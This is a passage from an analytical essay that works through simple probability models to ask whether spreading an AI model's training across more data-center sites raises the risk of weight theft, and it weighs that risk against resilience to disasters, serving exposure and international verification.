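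But those breaches mostly hit ordinary organizations. A developer that disconnects its weights from the internet closes the easier routes, and a determined attacker then has to get in through buildings, suppliers or staff. RAND's example is Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. According to press reports that RAND cites, the attackers set up several front companies and attacked five vendors to get a single mechanic with a USB device into the plant. Better digital security therefore makes the number of sites matter more, because the remaining routes are local to each site.

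The categories also overlap. The thieves who stole customer data from the retailer Target first broke into its heating and air-conditioning contractor, then used the contractor's access to enter Target's network. A careless contractor at one AI site could similarly give intruders a way into a system that all the sites share. Sites with separate guards may also depend on one supplier for their alarms and cameras, and a break-in at that supplier could expose them all. Intruders who broke into the camera company Verkada gained access to more than 100,000 security cameras.

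### The simple model

Suppose a thief has a probability p of stealing the weights from any one site, and the outcome at one site doesn't affect the others. Each site then stays safe with probability 1 − p, and all n sites stay safe with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the thief succeeds at one or more sites is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Chance of theft at each site (p) | One site | Two sites | Four sites | Ten sites |
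|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 4.9% |
| 5% | 5% | 9.75% | 18.5% | 40.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 93.8% | 99.9% |

When p, the chance of theft at any one site, is small, the total risk grows almost in proportion to the number of sites. The second site adds p × (1 − p), which is 4.75 percentage points if p is 5%, 25 points if p is 50%, and 4.75 points if p is 95%. A second site therefore adds the most risk when security is mediocre. It adds little when security is excellent, or when security is so poor that the developer would probably lose the weights anyway.

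Nobody knows the real value of p. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on advanced AI, found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though it apparently doesn't count the leaks at Meta and Mistral as theft. The lack of public cases is weak evidence of a low p, because several national security experts told RAND that most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about never became public. The report also cites research suggesting that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. For the same building, the first row of the table might apply to a criminal gang and the last row to a state's top-priority operation.

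### Where the model breaks down

#### Shared systems

The formula assumes that every theft is local to one site, but a thief could also break into something all the sites share, such as the program that directs the training run. If the chance of that is s and the chance of a purely local theft at each site is m, the total risk is 1 − (1 − s) × (1 − m)^n. Adding sites changes only the (1 − m)^n factor.

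In every row below, the risk at one site is 5%. The rows differ in how much of that 5% is local.

| Local risk at each site | Two sites | Four sites |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (all of it) | 9.75% | 18.5% |
| 2.5% (half of it) | 7.4% | 11.9% |
| 0.6% (12% of it, as in the breaches RAND cites) | 5.6% | 6.7% |
| None | 5% | 5% |

If thieves of model weights behaved like the thieves in that database, a second site would add about half a percentage point to the risk of theft. For weights on an isolated network, the added risk is probably closer to the figures in the first two rows.

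The formula also assumes that s stays the same as the developer adds sites, but it may not. A new site needs administrators, and each of them may get a login to the shared systems.

#### A fixed budget

If a developer spreads the same security budget over more sites, p rises at each of them. If, for illustration, halving the money spent on a site doubled its p, two sites would each have a 10% risk and a combined risk of 19%, instead of the 9.75% they would have at 5% each. Four sites would each have a 20% risk and a combined risk of 59%.

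The assumption is probably too pessimistic, since a developer has to pay for guards, hardened walls and vetted staff at each site, but pays only once for secure software, chip features and tests by outside experts. The worry about money is still reasonable. Brundage says companies raise their security gradually and do as much as they think they can afford, and he doesn't expect that to stop sophisticated state attackers.

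#### The weakest site

Finding the least secure site is more useful than counting sites, because a thief who can choose will go there. Suppose two sites each have a 2% risk of theft and a third has a 10% risk. If thieves try all three, the combined risk is 13.6%. Closing one of the safer sites would lower it only to 11.8%, while bringing the third site up to the standard of the others would lower it to 5.9%.

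A site's location can make it the least secure, however much the developer spends on protecting it. RAND warns that companies will find it much harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil. On the day of Myanmar's 2021 coup, the military sent armed soldiers into data centers across the country. Adding a training site in another country exposes the weights to another government that could do the same.

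The risk also depends on the number of attempts. RAND's experts estimated the chance that a single operation succeeds, and RAND notes that many attempts raise the overall chance. The simple formula assumes at least one attempt per site. If a state can mount only one major operation, its chance of success stays at 5% even if it can choose among four equally protected sites.

### Why two or three training sites may matter little

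Once a developer releases a model, training sites account for only a small part of the risk of theft. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes a way to hide weights in the memory of chips that serve customers, contrasts training with serving. Training tends to run on purpose-built clusters whose setup the developer controls closely, while serving spreads the weights over rented chips, shared data centers and distant regions. The weights also stay the same through millions of requests, so a thief has longer to collect them. A paper proposing a defense for serving is likely to stress the dangers of that stage, but the contrast is hard to dispute.

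The number of copies grows even faster. If each copy takes up 16 chips, as in ByteDance's trillion-parameter reinforcement learning test, 100,000 chips serving customers hold 6,250 complete copies, compared with 100 in the example pre-training run on the same number of chips.

Suppose a company serves a model from 20 sites and trains it at one more, with a 1% risk of theft at each. The simple formula gives a total risk of 19.0%. Adding a second training site raises this to 19.8%. If the second site later serves customers too, it would have received the weights anyway, so training there only exposes them a few months earlier.

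Training at two sites may not increase the risk of theft during training. Suppose the risk at one site is 5% per year, spread evenly over time. A 200-day run at one site then has a risk of about 2.8%. If a second site of the same size halves the training time, each site holds the weights for 100 days. The total is still 200 days, so the risk is still about 2.8%. This holds only if the developer erases the weights at one site when the run ends.

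This argument is weaker than it looks from the arithmetic. An attacker can plant a device during construction or place an employee years in advance, and the theft itself may take minutes. These risks depend on whether the weights are ever at the site, not on how long they stay there.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives another reason to worry less about the main training run. It says an attacker's most immediate target is likely to be the weights after post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning. It also notes that many people have access to a model's weights because many teams help collect data and train it. A developer with a limited security budget could reasonably spend more of it on protecting the finished model and reducing that access than on removing a second pre-training site. But a checkpoint from the last week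 of pre-training is nearly as good as the final pre-training checkpoint, and a thief could do the post-training for much less than the cost of the whole model.

### Models that nobody has released

The comparison with serving doesn't apply before release, when a model exists only where the developer trains, tests and uses it. In the 1% example, a second site then raises the risk from 1% to almost 2%, compared with 19.0% to 19.8% when the model is also being served to customers. Copies made for evaluation and reinforcement learning have the same effect if they leave the training site, so a developer who worries about a second pre-training site should worry about those too.

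An unreleased model may also be the one most worth stealing. Anyone can pay to use a released model, so stealing one mainly lets the thief run it without restrictions. Stealing an unreleased model gives the thief abilities that nobody else outside the company has. Thiergart and colleagues expect states to have strong reasons to acquire a model that can automate AI research, or to stop a rival from having one. If developers keep their best models internal for long periods, each extra site will add meaningfully to the risk of theft for longer.

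Brundage disagrees that protecting AI systems from states is hopeless. He proposes concentrating heavy protection on the weights of the most capable models, at the data center. No weights would leave without approval from several parties, and equipment at both ends of every cable would let only certain kinds of data through. He argues that this is realistic because the weights are so large and almost nobody, including most researchers, needs direct access to them.

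That plan doesn't require a single site. But it suits data centers that run models better than data centers that train one together, because a filter on the cable can't easily tell training updates from weights. Brundage also writes that a company would find a security measure untenable if it slowed research or product development by, say, 50%. Giving up a second site that would halve the length of a training run would slow the training itself by about that much, so a company is unlikely to give it up voluntarily unless it has a large enough campus.

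Keeping the weights at few sites could also help countries check each other's use of AI. Inspectors can check how a model is used only if they can watch every running copy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore suggests confining the weights, during both training and deployment, to a small number of places, such as the data center that trained the model and perhaps a few others. Two or three training sites would fit this plan, but a stolen copy would defeat it, and so would serving the model from dozens of rented data centers.

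*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats distributed training as a problem for governments and warns that spreading a run across many sites makes it harder to detect and shut down. It also describes possible benefits, such as less concentration of power, but these depend on many organizations contributing to a model, so a company linking two of its own campuses would not provide them. The company would also find it harder to shut a model down, since it would have to erase the weights at each site.

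### What a second site protects against

A second site can save a training run from a disaster at the first. Google's Kurian made this point about power trouble, but there are worse examples from recent wars. Connor Martin's *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) describes Iranian drone strikes in March 2026 that hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. In September, Amazon concluded that it couldn't restore the data that customers had kept only at two of these sites. Most customers got their systems running again in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy.

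Martin argues that data centers are hard to defend because they are large and can't move, and hard to replace because they take so much money and labor to build. Both problems are worse when a single campus holds a company's entire training capacity. A state could also sabotage a data center instead of stealing from it. Thiergart and colleagues include a model's availability among the things SL5 should protect, and they would base the building rules on whether a company wants to stop only theft or sabotage as well.

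If each site has a 1% chance of destruction during a run and the risks are independent, adding a second site cuts the chance of losing everything from 1% to 0.01%, a hundredfold reduction, while roughly doubling the risk of theft. This assumes that either site can continue alone, so the model can't be split between them. Destruction can also hit several sites at once, just as theft can. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centers of the Russian internet company Yandex, including the ones that housed its three supercomputers.

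Destruction of a site is also easier to recover from than theft. A developer that loses a site can restore the model from a backup and continue on other chips, or at worst pay to train it again, but it can't get stolen weights back.

A developer can get much of the protection against disaster without a second complete copy, by storing encrypted checkpoints far from the training site and keeping the key somewhere else. A thief would then need both. If the chance of stealing each is 5% and the two are independent, the chance of stealing both is 0.25%. If a courier carried the checkpoints once a day, to comply with the draft SL5 standard, the developer could lose a day of training in a disaster, plus the training done during the courier's journey.

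A backup preserves the model but doesn't provide the chips to continue training it. A developer with a second campus could use it for work that doesn't involve the protected weights, and load a complete copy of the weights there only if the first campus failed. The second campus would need the same walls, guards and chip security from the start, because nobody could add them during an emergency. The developer would also give up the extra speed of training on both campuses while both were working.
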